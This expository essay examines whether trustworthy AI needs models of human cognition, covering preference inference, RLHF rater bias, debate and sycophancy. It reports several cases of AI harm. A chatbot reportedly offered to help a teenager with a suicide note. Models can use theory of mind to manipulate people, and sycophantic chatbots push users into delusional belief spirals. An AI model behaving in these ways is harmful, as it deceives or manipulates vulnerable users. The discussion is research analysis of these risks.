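# Whether trustworthy advanced AI needs models of human cognition and behaviour

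## What the claim says and what counts as a model of a human

A human model is any part of an AI system that represents how people think, feel or act and can be used to make predictions about them. Such models are common. A film recommender has one made of statistics about what viewers with similar histories watched next, and a driver-assistance system has one that forecasts whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have learned a great deal about people from human-written text. Some researchers claim that an advanced AI system cannot deserve trust unless it has a human model that stays accurate for new people in new situations. Critics reply that a trustworthy system can do without one, or that nobody could verify such a model, and Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant have warned that human models bring dangers of their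 own.

"Trustworthy" means deserving of reliance, and people often rely on things that do not deserve it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) sets appropriate reliance as the design aim, rather than maximum acceptance, because a program can appear confident, warm and empathetic without any demonstrated competence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes emotional trust, which grows from ties that make a person comfortable relying on another. A chatbot may win that kind of trust from a lonely user regardless of how good its advice is, so surveys of how much people trust chatbots are weak evidence of whether chatbots are trustworthy. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that an aligned system will often have to gauge and counter its users' excess trust, which already requires a modest model of humans.

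### Pavlick's statement and the ARIA institute

Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, has stated a compact version of the claim. She directs the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA), for which the US National Science Foundation announced a five-year, $20 million grant in July 2025. In Brown's announcement, she said that any AI system that interacts with people, especially people in distress, "needs a strong understanding of the human it's interacting with". She said it also needs a deep causal understanding of the world and of how its own behaviour affects the world, and has to be transparent about the reasons for its recommendations.

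ARIA works on mental and behavioural health because the field contains many of the hard problems that current AI cannot handle, Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald (*Brown awarded $20 million to lead artificial intelligence research institute*, 2025). Brown Alumni Magazine discusses the institute in the context of a 16-year-old Californian's death by suicide in April 2025. According to the magazine, his father discovered that ChatGPT had offered to help with a suicide note and had dissuaded the boy from telling his parents about his distress; the family sued that August.

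The grant summary at C4TBH, a partner centre for technology and behavioural health, divides the work under three headings. "Grounding" covers models that learn efficiently, generalise and represent causes. "Instructability" covers how people come to trust AI and how to describe a system's internal processing to them. "Alignment" covers what it means for a system to be aligned and how to measure that in ethically complicated settings. ARIA's website also lists realistic simulators of human behaviour, nicknamed crash test dummies, for stress-testing AI systems before release. Brown University (2025) reports that the researchers also discussed a Consumer Reports-style measure of trustworthiness for mental-health systems at the launch in November 2025. These are all plans, and Pavlick leaves open the possibility that some of the systems in question should not exist.

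The July announcement also bluntly described the language models of the day as having no mental model of the world, no understanding of chains of cause and effect and little intuition about people's internal states. That was contestable even then. Brown Alumni Magazine describes an experiment by Pavlick and a colleague in which GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020, was given a few examples of what "left" means in a simple grid and worked out "right" on its own. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) makes the milder claim that current models have difficulty understanding human minds and feelings. The claim about trust does not depend on who is right, because if today's models already understand people well, they meet one of its conditions.

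### The argument, step by step

Pavlick's sentence is a conclusion, and the announcement gives no derivation. An example helps to supply one. A man writes to a chatbot late one evening. He lost his job last week, he says, and he wants to know how to transfer his dog's registration to his sister and how to close a bank account. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. The right reply depends on what is going on in him. If he is moving abroad for work, he needs the forms. If he is putting his affairs in order before killing himself, a brisk checklist could do harm.
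2. His message does not settle which it is, so the system has to infer it.
3. The reply will change him. A kind question might get him talking, while a pasted warning might end the conversation. A correct reading of his present state is therefore too little, and the system has to foresee what each possible reply would do.
4. Nobody can write out in advance a rule for every such person and message, so the inference has to hold for cases unlike those behind the model.

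So a system that deserves this man's reliance needs a human model that generalises and covers both his feelings and the system's own effects on him.

Step 1 is hard to deny in his case but plainly false for much other work. A program that predicts how proteins fold, for example, has no user whose mood matters. Step 4 looks like the weak step. A system with hardly any model of a human might serve him well if it followed a fixed policy of asking everyone who mentions a recent loss how they are, and passing doubtful cases to a person.

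*AI and World Models* (2026) gives a different argument for necessity, based on certification. It holds that an AI system can be reliable, safe and certifiable only if there is a tractable theory of how the whole system performs, including its world model (its internal representation of how things are and how they change). That world model must cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. A system that interacts with a user also needs an explicit, stable model of their "common ground", a linguistics term for what both parties take as shared. The paper adds that engineers must be able to prove things about these components, so they have to build them with symbolic AI or established software methods rather than neural networks. This would rule out the whole approach behind today's chatbots. Requiring a tractable theory also goes beyond what trustworthiness requires, because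 a system could deserve reliance before anybody had a theory good enough to prove it.

An older version of the claim is broader and looser. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Douglas Lenat and Gary Marcus list 16 capabilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. These include explanation, deduction and theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others and use them to predict what they will do.

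### Cognition, affect and the kinds of human model

Cognition covers what the man believes, notices and infers, for example that no employer will want him at fifty-five or that his sister's garden would suit the dog. Affect covers emotions, moods and the feelings that influence judgement. He may feel so hopeless that any plan beyond next week looks pointless. Behaviour is what he does, including typing the question. Only his behaviour reaches the chatbot, and very different beliefs and moods could produce the same two lines of text.

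Researchers have several names for a representation of hidden mental states. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) uses "mental world model" for an AI agent's representation of the beliefs, intentions and emotions of its users or of other agents. *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics* (2025) adds values, preferences and personality traits to this list, and finds much less investment in models of social life than in models of physics.

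Whether a model of a human should represent emotion separately is partly an empirical question. *Large Emotional World Model* (2025) introduces a dataset of 10,850 transitions, each recording a situation, the emotion in it, an action, and the emotion and situation that followed. The system first predicts the next emotion, then uses that prediction to predict the next situation. The paper reports consistent gains in predicting situations, understanding emotion and general reasoning, which is a reason to think that representing emotion separately helps. However, a model without a separate variable for emotion might still represent the same information in another form.

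Models of humans also differ in whether they are explicit or learned. *SimAI* (2026), a system that simulates patients, uses an explicit network whose nodes stand for stimuli, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations, and whose links show which of these cause, trigger or reinforce others. A clinician could read such a network for the man with the dog (job loss, the thought that he is a burden, shame, withdrawal) and object to a particular link. A learned model is stored in the weights of a trained neural network, and finding the part that concerns shame is itself a research problem. Collins and colleagues, in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024), want to combine the two, using large pre-trained networks alongside explicit representations of, for example, agents thinking about other agents.

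Models also differ in what they are meant to describe. A predictive model is meant only to forecast what people do, whereas a process model is also meant to represent the mental steps behind it. Suppose that, in chat records, people who ask about closing a bank account nearly always want the procedure. A predictive model built on those records would forecast that this man wants the procedure too, and the same forecast would be right for most people who ask. A process model that represented how hopelessness leads people to settle their affairs might pick him out. It could also misrepresent how hopelessness works and predict less accurately. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) objects that AI models of human decisions typically do not try to replicate cognitive processes and often miss the rules of thumb that people use. It holds that trustworthy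 tools for certain applications require an accurate simulation of those processes.

A population model describes people in general, while an individual model describes a particular person. Published accuracy figures make this difference easy to overlook. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) reports correlations of 0.76 to 0.87 between language models' assessments and aggregate human ratings. Even a correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variance in the ratings unexplained, and the ratings are themselves pooled human opinions, which could be wrong about whether a particular person means to harm himself.

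### What "generalisable" demands

A human model is generalisable if it stays accurate for people, tasks and circumstances that were absent from its data. Generalising to new tasks is harder than it sounds, because a model that learned to recognise despair in therapy transcripts must also recognise it in a question about dog registration. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that leading AI models tend to fail beyond standard examples and clearly reason about other minds only when explicitly asked to. The man asking about dog registration does not ask the AI to consider his state of mind. The paper relies on earlier experiments for this finding, so newer systems may do better, and it acknowledges that it is unsettled whether current tests measure theory of mind in a meaningful sense.

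People's behaviour is hardest to predict in circumstances that the AI system itself creates. Howes, Jokinen and Oulasvirta (2023) argue in *Towards machines that understand people* that a machine cooperating with people must estimate their state and also predict how they will adapt to what it does. They propose predicting the behaviour that would be approximately optimal for someone with human-like limits. This method has the advantage of not needing records of the same situation.

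Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, distinguish predicting a person's response from predicting the effect of a system's move. Let *h* be the conversation so far, *a* the system's next move and *Y* the person's response. Recorded conversations let a model estimate P(*Y* | *h*, *a*), the probability of a response given that somebody happened to make that move. Choosing a move requires P(*Y* | *h*, do(*a*)), where do(*a*) means that the system sets the move itself. The two probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose counsellors gave a helpline number mostly to callers who already sounded worst, and the records leave out how they sounded. Bad outcomes will then be more common in the data after a helpline number was given, and a model that treats this pattern as cause and effect will predict that callers are safer without the number. Jiang and Wang point out that assigning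 moves at random removes this problem. Observational records can be used to estimate a move's effect only if the history captures what drove the original choices, the move is well defined and the data cover it.

People may also change over months of use. Kim, in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, argues that proposals for human oversight wrongly treat the human as a stable reference point, and cites a cross-sectional study of 301 people in the United States as evidence that the change is already measurable. A cross-sectional study measures each person once, so it can show that heavier users differ from lighter ones but not that use changed them. The worry is still reasonable, and if it is right, a successful system can make its model of its users out of date by changing them.

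### Who needs the model, and how good it must be

Pavlick places the understanding in the AI system, but developers could have it instead. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argue in *AI safety needs social scientists* that aligning advanced AI with human values requires resolving uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and bias, and that only experiments on people can resolve them. Evaluators could also be the ones who have the understanding. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a second language model plays a user with a specified psychological vulnerability and tries to draw unsafe replies from the chatbot under test.

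ARIA's comparison with crash test dummies suggests that developers could use a model of humans to make a system safe without building that model into the system. A car can protect its passengers without containing any model of a human body, because engineers learned from dummies what a body can withstand. The comparison fails where the right action depends on something that only the system encounters. No developer is present when the man writes to the chatbot, so the chatbot has to use what the developers know about despair, either by following a policy they set beforehand or by applying a model when it replies.

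*CogGym* (2026) notes that some theorists of cognitive science consider it inherently intractable for an AI model to fully replicate human behaviour. The claim about trust requires a much less accurate model. Suppose a needless "are you all right?" does harm *c*, and asking a person in real danger averts harm *H*. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds *c*/*H*. If *H* is ten thousand times *c*, the threshold is one in ten thousand, and a crude model will do. Calling the police to the man's door would require a correspondingly better model, because a false alarm would do far more harm.

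### Necessary, sufficient, useful

A human model is necessary for a task if no system without one deserves to be relied on for that task, and sufficient if every system with one does. It is merely useful if it makes a system more likely to deserve reliance. The claim that trustworthy advanced AI needs human models is a claim of necessity. Experiments in which a human model improves results show only that it is useful, and a single system that served a person well without one would refute the claim for similar cases.

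A system that predicts people more accurately does not always do its task better. Jiang and Wang point out that a negotiation assistant can reach a good deal without predicting the other side's response accurately. They also discuss a 2014 study of educational games by Mandel and colleagues, in which the model's predictions of unseen learners improved while the teaching policy chosen with its help earned less reward.

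*Trust in AI* (2022) treats an AI system as a tool whose behaviour people can check by running it repeatedly on identical input. It concludes that such black-box interaction is both necessary and sufficient for trust, so people don't need to look inside the system. On that view, a human model matters only through the behaviour it produces. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues instead that the trustworthiness of systems designed to mimic human thinking also depends on how they decide. The behavioural view seems right for narrow tasks that testers can repeat. It seems less adequate for the man, because no tester will have tried his exact message and history. Relying on the system in his case means extrapolating from tested cases to an untested one, and knowing how the system decides is one of the few things that could justify doing so.

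### Understanding people, resembling them and caring about them

A model of humans cannot be enough to make an AI trustworthy, because a system could understand people without caring about them, as a good confidence trickster does. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) says that whether advanced AI would understand human values "was never in question", and calls better theory of mind dual-use. The ability that helps a system cooperate with people also helps it manipulate them, by influencing them in ways that bypass or exploit their reasoning, against their interests or without their knowledge. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024) proposes training for concern as well as insight, because the ability to infer people's thoughts could otherwise be used against them.

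Modelling humans is also different from resembling them. Lenat and Marcus want theory of mind in a machine that need not think exactly as humans do, and *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) says that alignment does not require humans and AI to have similar capabilities. In *The Empathy Gap*, however, D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney (2022) distinguish forecasting a person's behaviour from taking on that person's perspective, and argue that AI can do only the forecasting and so cannot judge whether someone is trustworthy. If they are right, at least one kind of understanding requires some resemblance to the person understood.

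Advocates want a model of humans for three purposes. The first is preference inference, which means working out what a person wants from choices, ratings or instructions. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, in Edge's *Aerodynamics For Cognition*, gives this as a reason to build good models of how people think and behave. The man who asked for two procedures may also want somebody to notice how he is. The second purpose is to predict how a reply will affect him. The third is to reason in a way that he can check. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many high-stakes settings need cognitive alignment, which means that the system reaches its judgements by reasoning similar to its users' own and reports that reasoning faithfully. A human model could be indispensable for one of these purposes and merely convenient for another.

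## Working out what people want from what they do

To infer what somebody wants from what she does, an AI system needs a record of her choices and an assumption about how wants lead to choices. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe preference inference as finding preferences *p* for which *B*(*p*) = *b*, where *b* is the person's behaviour and *B* is the mapping from preferences to behaviour. This mapping is a human model. Behaviour also depends on beliefs, planning, attention and memory, so a mistake about any of these can lead to a mistake about what the person wants.

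Critch and Krueger give the example of a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. An intern who assumes that the doctor has her facts right must conclude that the doctor means to harm the patient, or that the allergy has gone. An intern who allows for false beliefs will suspect that the doctor doesn't know about the allergy, and will ask.

### The noisy-choice formula

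Most research on preference inference assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them but sometimes slip. Researchers call this noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, and write it as

P(*a*) ∝ exp(β*R*(*a*)).

Here P(*a*) is the probability that the person chooses option *a*, and *R*(*a*) is how much she values it. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each option's actual probability is its exp(β*R*(*a*)) divided by the sum of these terms over all the options. β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost never picks a worse one. When choices have later consequences, researchers replace *R*(*a*) with a value that includes the rewards she can expect afterwards.

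Suppose a woman's phone records show that she scrolls through videos instead of going to bed on 73% of evenings. Only differences in value matter, so we can set the value of sleep to 0. With β = 1, the formula gives 73% when scrolling is worth +1, because e/(e + 1) is about 0.73. The system infers that she prefers scrolling to sleep.

Now suppose that impulsiveness adds 2 to the pull of whatever is immediately available, without making it any more worth having. The total pull of scrolling still has to be +1 to match the record, so its real value is 1 − 2 = −1, and she would rather sleep. The record is identical in both cases, and the human model alone decides the answer. A recommender built on the first model would offer her more videos, whereas one built on the second might offer to stop at eleven. (A recommender could also raise its score by making her more impulsive, but that is changing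 her wants or her self-control instead of learning about them.)

Adjusting β to allow for more or less noise does not help, because it changes the size of the inferred value of scrolling but not its sign. Doubling β would halve the value to +0.5, and halving β would raise it to +2. A bias can reverse the sign, making people appear to want what they would rather avoid.

Knowing that people are biased is also not enough, because the model must include the right bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The obvious explanation is that the student underestimated the work. A system that instead assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards may infer that he enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues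 add that nobody would want an AI system to act on that inference by deleting the draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

### Why more observation does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal the right model of a person, however much of it is observed. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* specifies how much she values each action in each situation. The planner *p* (a different *p* from the one in ARCHES) turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what she does in every situation. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy, and any pair for which *p*(*R*) = π explains it.

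Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows a person's whole policy, π, and so can already predict everything she will do. Even then, every possible reward function fits her behaviour, because each can be paired with a planner that outputs π regardless of the reward function it receives. An AI system that acts on the wrong reward function could do very badly by her. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function that it cannot rule out under which its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done for her) is at least half of the worst possible.

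Scientists often face too many explanations, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. Some absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any can be:

- The woman values nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour anyway.
- She values exactly what she does in each situation and nothing else, and she is perfectly rational.
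- She dislikes exactly what she does in each situation, and always picks the worst option.

Each of these programs is a description of the policy plus a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. The absurd explanations are therefore within a few lines of the minimum length. The same reasoning also leaves the sign of the reward function undetermined. Any sensible pair (*p*, *R*) has a reversed pair (−*p*, −*R*), in which the person wants the opposite of everything but acts as if those wants were reversed. The reversed pair predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple.

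The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could rig a language to make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They support this by pointing to how much detail a sensible planner must contain, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, even with their own earlier judgements. The sign problem is damaging even if the conjecture is false.

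To choose between explanations, a system needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. It cannot derive these from observation alone. One example is the assumption that the pull of the phone at bedtime is not part of what she values. People must share many such assumptions, because they often agree about who is being irrational. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that machines can learn what people want, but somebody has to supply something besides the behaviour. Language models may pick up many of the shared assumptions from human writing, which often discusses what people really want. But writing is behaviour too, and treating it as mostly sincere is another normative assumption. Models of moral decisions that researchers build from people's choices also depend on normative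 assumptions.

A model could predict a person's behaviour perfectly and still leave open what they want. A process model, which describes the steps behind a choice, has a better chance, as Armstrong and Mindermann show with a game of poker. Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing, and in this hand the two aims are opposites. If she works out her odds from the cards and calls because they are good, she wants the money. If she judges from Bob's confidence that she will probably lose, and calls for that reason, she wants to flatter him. The steps therefore show which aim she has when the call alone does not, provided that the observer knows what they mean. Processes in a brain aren't labelled the way a variable in a computer program might be named "chance of winning".

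### How far a wrong human model misleads

Any model of humans will be imperfect, so it matters how quickly its errors distort the inferred wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several kinds of irrationality. Some kinds made people's wants easier to infer, as long as the inference used the right model of the irrationality. When the inference always assumed noisy rationality with β = 10, the wrong model reduced accuracy far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a simulated person who sees at most four steps ahead heads for a poor reward because the better one is beyond that range. Inference based on noisy rationality then assigns the poor reward nearly the same value as the better one.

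*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies the problem more generally and reports both discouraging and encouraging results. The discouraging one is a theorem about tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any record of behaviour and any assumed human model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose wants are so far from the inferred ones that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. The construction is contrived, though, because it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the record.

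The good news needs an assumption. Let θ* be the numbers that describe a person's true wants and θ̃ the system's estimate of them. Hong and colleagues assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in θ, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount *c*. Roughly, raising the value of an option that someone already prefers must never make her switch to another. They then prove that

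expected ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*,

where *D* is the average divergence between what the person does and what the model would expect of someone with her true wants. Halving the error in the human model halves the ceiling on the error in the inferred wants.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. In simulations, small errors in modelling short-sightedness or overconfidence led to small errors in inferring wants. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and inferred the pad's location from how people flew. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. These estimates improved as the researchers shifted the assumed player from near-perfect towards one that imitated the real players.

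This is a good reason to improve human models, but it is less reassuring about the woman with the phone. Under the noisy-choice model, somebody who values scrolling at −1 would scroll on 27% of evenings, but she scrolls on 73%. *D* is therefore large, and the theorem allows a large error. Nobody can measure *D* without already knowing what she wants, because the wrong model, once fitted, matches her record exactly. Hong and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the right model would identify the true wants uniquely. They also warn that anyone who relies on their bound where its assumption fails could draw catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it, and they give a simple navigation task where the assumption fails.

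Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. Their simulated people moved around small grids containing rewards and penalties. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network learned how they planned, and the researchers then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce their behaviour. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add information or an assumption. In one version they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. In another they first trained it to imitate a perfectly rational planner, so that learning started from the assumption that people are close to rational.

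The test was how much of the available reward a planner could collect by acting on the inferred wants. Averaged over all the simulated people, the planner collected 67% when people were assumed to be perfectly rational and 80% when they were assumed to be noisily rational. When a network learned their biases instead, the planner collected about 90% if the network was given some true rewards and 86% if it started from a near-rational model of people. With neither, the planner collected 3%.

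Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted a simulated person's moves when the walls of the grid changed. For a perfectly rational person, a version without the near-rational start predicted best, getting 72% of moves right, but acting on the wants it inferred collected 3% of the reward. An exact planning calculation predicted 26% of moves and collected 98% of the reward. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers all the prediction scores. Even so, the results suggest that judging a human model by its predictions can favour one that gets people's wants wrong.

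Shah and colleagues drew a more practical conclusion, that approximation errors in their learned planners lost more reward than learning the biases gained. For the perfectly rational person, the planners collected only about 86% of the possible reward, compared with 98% for the exact calculation. That gap reflects the networks of 2019 and could shrink, but a better network would still need a starting assumption about rationality.

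### Raters and supervisors

Chatbot developers use preference inference on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a "reward model" learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Reward models usually use the noisy-choice formula with two options. This is a very crude model of human choice, but it has helped to produce chatbots that many people find useful, so it is not obvious why anyone would need a better one.

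Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that the crude model is reasonable in many cases, especially where one reply is clearly better. It requires raters to share an understanding of what they are judging and hold stable views, and the interface to record those views without distorting them. They object to applying the model to judgements about values, such as whether a reply is harmful, politically neutral or emotionally supportive. Survey researchers found in the 1960s that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers, apparently because they had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Other people form a preference on the spot, so they choose differently when the same odds are described as "90% survival" or "10% mortality". Raters can also interpret the same word differently, and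 one may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting.

In tests on two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly a fifth of the verdicts therefore depended on an assumption about people, namely whose answers to count. The new verdicts are not necessarily right, because consistent raters may share a bias.

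Collecting more ratings averages out random errors but not the errors raters share. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out that RLHF assumes raters judge rationally and in line with their long-term aims, although psychologists and economists have found that people's mistakes are systematic. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises standard RLHF for treating all feedback as equally reliable, and proposes changing the assumption about how rational raters are. Giving suspect ratings a lower β would make them count for less. But, as with the scrolling, no positive β can correct a judgement that a bias has reversed.

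Developers could replace human raters with language models, but this can add errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured preferences for sycophantic replies, which agree with users or flatter them. Language models acting as judges favoured such replies about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Supervision becomes harder when people have to judge work they could not do themselves. In *AI safety needs social scientists*, Irving and Askell note that a person may give a wrong answer even when a right one exists, because she is biased, lacks expertise or cannot think the question through in the time she has. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Debate could help a good judge reach answers she would never have found alone, but a poor judge would reward arguments that exploit her weaknesses,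 and training would then produce more of them. Irving and Askell did not know which kind of judge most people are, so they proposed experiments in which humans also play the debaters, to test whether honest debaters win, whether training improves judges and whether good judgement carries over to new subjects.

Irving and Askell's informal debate trials show how such experiments can expose problems that have little to do with machine learning. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the layperson believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater did not notice and so never corrected. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem. Researchers could use such findings to choose judges and set the rules, without building a human model into the AI system.

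Critch and Krueger come closer to requiring the system itself to contain a model of people. They want models of human cognition partly for when an AI system hands a decision back to a person, who may find the situation too complex or be misled by a common bias. They also compare two rules for deferring to people. Under one, the system defers when the person is more likely to be right than it is. Under the other, it defers when the person will believe that it should have deferred. The rules lead to different actions when people are mistaken but want to keep control, and both need an estimate of what the person believes. Self-driving cars already face a simple version of the handover problem, because they must allow for a driver's reaction time before returning control. Engineers can measure reaction times in advance and build in a margin, but it is much harder to do this for whether a tired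 official has understood a plan.

### Whether a system can simply ask

A system that is unsure what people want could ask them. Asking is clearly a good idea for the woman with the phone. She can answer "Shall I stop the videos at eleven?" in a second, and her answer is probably better evidence of what she wants than a year of scrolling.

Asking also has a formal basis. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff but only the human knows what determines it. The robot therefore gains by learning what the human wants, and the human gains by teaching it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games and uses it to relax the original assumption that the human is rational.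 In the solutions, the human acts partly to teach the robot, and the robot serves her better by treating her actions as teaching.

An AI system needs a model of people to interpret their actions as lessons, and a more elaborate model can do worse than a simple one. Critch and Krueger cite experiments by Milli and Dragan in which robots that interpreted people literally were more robust than robots that interpreted their actions as lessons, even when the people were trying to teach. So the objection that crude models are enough has some experimental support here too.

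If the system asks people what they want, it still has to interpret their answers, which are also behaviour. The woman may agree at breakfast to the eleven o'clock limit and then override it at night. Choosing which answer to follow also requires a normative assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people with no opinion often answer anyway. People may also not know enough to answer well.

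The system also has to decide what to ask. Critch and Krueger imagine a chief executive who tells an employee to increase profits. She doesn't tell him not to hack a competitor's bank account, and he could not check every such possibility with her. He needs a fair idea of what she would object to in order to know which questions are worth her time. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about values. A system could ask someone to make infinitely many comparisons. To find out whether they value integrity, it might ask them to choose between telling the truth and being kind, but it would need some understanding of integrity to know that this question is relevant.

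A modest model of people may be enough for much of this, especially if mistakes are easy to undo. Irving and Askell argue that a system that recognises when it is uncertain can usually do nothing while people deliberate. That works for an assistant that books holidays, but much less well for a chatbot talking to the man who asked about his dog's registration, because leaving him without a reply might also do harm.

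Edelman and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong thing to infer. A preference ordering records that someone ranks A above B, but not why. A person who puts her career before her relationships has the same ordering whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Economists and philosophers have tried to refine preferences, for example by excluding choices made under addiction or by asking what a fully informed person would choose. Edelman and colleagues reply that these refinements depend on outside judgements about what counts as addiction or full information. Their argument comes from philosophy, but Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion from computer science.

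One proposal is to build "thick models of value", which would distinguish lasting values such as love or responsibility from tastes, fads and addictions, and would represent the reasons behind those values. An assistant that helps someone with her health might find that she wants vitality and joy, not just the longest possible life. Her reasons should also help the assistant in new situations. If the model records that she values honesty because it makes trust possible, the assistant can use that reason when she faces a new kind of dilemma.

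The idea is attractive, but Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that it is mostly theoretical, with few implementations. It also requires someone to decide what can count as a value. The aim is to leave people free to choose their own values within those limits, but the limits could be wrong. The woman with the phone might sincerely say that an hour of silly videos is the best part of her day. A system that classed her scrolling as an addiction would overrule her, and her scrolling record could not show that the system was mistaken.

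## Predicting how an AI system's words affect people

Even with an exact model of what a user wants, a chatbot still has to choose its words, and those words change the frame of mind in which the user writes the next message. Pavlick therefore wants AI systems to model their own effects on users as well as the users themselves.

### The conversation loop

Each exchange with the man who asked about his dog's registration goes through the same steps:

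1. He is in some state, which includes what he believes, how he feels and what he intends.
2. The chatbot estimates that state from his message.
3. It chooses a reply on the basis of the estimate.
4. The reply changes what he believes and feels.
5. He writes again, and the chatbot revises its estimate.

Suppose the chatbot wrongly guesses at step 2 that he is moving abroad, and sends a cheerful checklist. He answers, "Thanks, that's clear." His answer fits the guess only because the checklist gave him nothing else to respond to. The chatbot now has more reason to think he is fine, and he may have concluded that nobody is going to ask. The chatbot can also make an error at step 4, if it reads him correctly but misjudges how its reply will affect him.

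*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models how a small bias grows in such a loop. The model can be applied to one of the man's worries, that no employer will want him at fifty-five. Suppose he is wrong and starts out undecided, at 50%. In each round he voices an opinion, which is more likely to be gloomy the gloomier he is. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion he has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. He assumes the chatbot is impartial and revises his belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence.

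Each gloomy report multiplies the odds he gives to being unemployable by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5. One report raises his belief from 50% to 60%, which makes his next remark more likely to be gloomy too. Three in a row raise it to 77%. Once he has received twelve more gloomy reports than hopeful ones, he is over 99% sure that he is unemployable, which Chandra and colleagues count as a "catastrophic" spiral.

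The simulation ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals almost never happened. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, they happened in half of the conversations, and the rate was clearly above the baseline even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every level, so fitting replies to the user's opinion does harm beyond that of the false information.

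These simulations use more or less arbitrary numbers, and the simulated user hears only from the chatbot, whereas someone who talks to family every day has another source of evidence. Chandra and colleagues also mention almost 300 cases, collected by the Human Line Project, in which people became confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. A collection of cases cannot show how common the problem is or how often the chatbot caused it.

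The sycophantic chatbot in the simulation has an excellent model of the user and chooses each reply by calculating exactly how his belief will change. It does harm because it uses these calculations to please him and considers only the next reply. A system that could forecast the whole conversation would predict the spiral, but it would still need a reason to avoid it.

### Why past conversations are a poor guide

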